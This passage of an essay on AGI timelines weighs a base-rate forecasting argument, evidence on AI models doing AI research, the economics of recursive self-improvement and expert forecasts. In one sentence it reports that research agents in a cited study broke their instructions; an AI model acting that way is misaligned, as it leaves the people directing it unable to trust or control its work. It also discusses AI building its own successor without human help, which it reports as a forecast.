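LeCun and Marcus mostly object to LLMs, so the middle rows are a fair choice for them. Someone who thinks the whole neural network approach is mistaken would have to use the last row or an even earlier date.

Alexander's list is also too short to test the rule properly. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would also have given a 25 per cent chance of the next advance within three years. It took another 34 years, but that doesn't refute the rule, which gave a wait at least that long a 21 per cent chance. The next advance as important as the transformer also might not be the one that leads to AGI. If two were necessary, and they arrived at a steady average rate that gave a 25 per cent chance of at least one in three years, the chance of two in that time would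 be only about 3 per cent.

Astral Codex Ten considers two objections. The first is that discoveries may get harder over time, but the growing number of researchers should make up for this. The second is that a new method might take years to develop, as ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist. This reply is less convincing for a method like Javed's, which may need different hardware and which the big laboratories have little reason to try while LLMs keep improving.

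Alexander succeeds in showing that "LLMs can't become AGI" doesn't imply "AGI is a long way off". The second claim requires a separate argument. His figures depend too heavily on the choice of starting date to be much use as a forecast.

### Models that do AI research

LLMs could also shorten the wait by helping to find the new method, which the successor claim denies. They already help to build AI systems. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

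Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which may be because Claude leads only 26 per cent of the work. If that share took no time and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, but a few slow steps, such as waiting for a large training run, would hold back everything else.

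OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028.

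Outsiders have much less evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents used general-purpose harnesses and had to decide for themselves how to investigate. With Claude Opus 4.8, they did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed both and rejected them. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. The agents' full records showed that they had broken instructions and repeated certain kinds of failure.

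Two papers are a very small sample, and NeurIPS rejects most of what people submit. Still, the study's findings match OpenAI's account of its own system as better at carrying out a plan than choosing one. Javed thinks people change a field by finding new abstractions, and he told Sequoia Capital that current systems completely lack this skill. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes "completely" doubtful, but a person chose the approach there too.

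Even if models learned to do all of the research, progress wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology helps to improve itself, as AI has done for a long time. Full automation means AI does all the research. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs.

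Fully automating AI research isn't enough to make progress accelerate. Suppose that AI does all the research, each generation works twice as fast as the last, and the first takes 12 months to build its successor. If each successor is three times as hard to build as the one before, progress slows down, and the next two generations will take 18 and then 27 months. If each is only 1.5 times as hard, progress speeds up, and they will take 9 months and then less than 7.

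Refuting the successor claim doesn't require any of this. If engineers at a company like AMI Labs build an AGI with the help of coding agents, LLMs will have contributed to it, even if every important idea came from a person. The claim is plausible only in a narrower form, that LLMs won't supply the decisive idea, and there is little evidence for or against that.

### Forecasts

Expert forecasts differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions of AGI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a much more demanding standard, a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median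 expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. But the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Individual researchers are just as divided. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said AGI is about a decade away. Sutskever, who thinks present methods will stall, told Patel in 2025 that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years off. The early end of his range is sooner than many forecasters expect AGI by any method.
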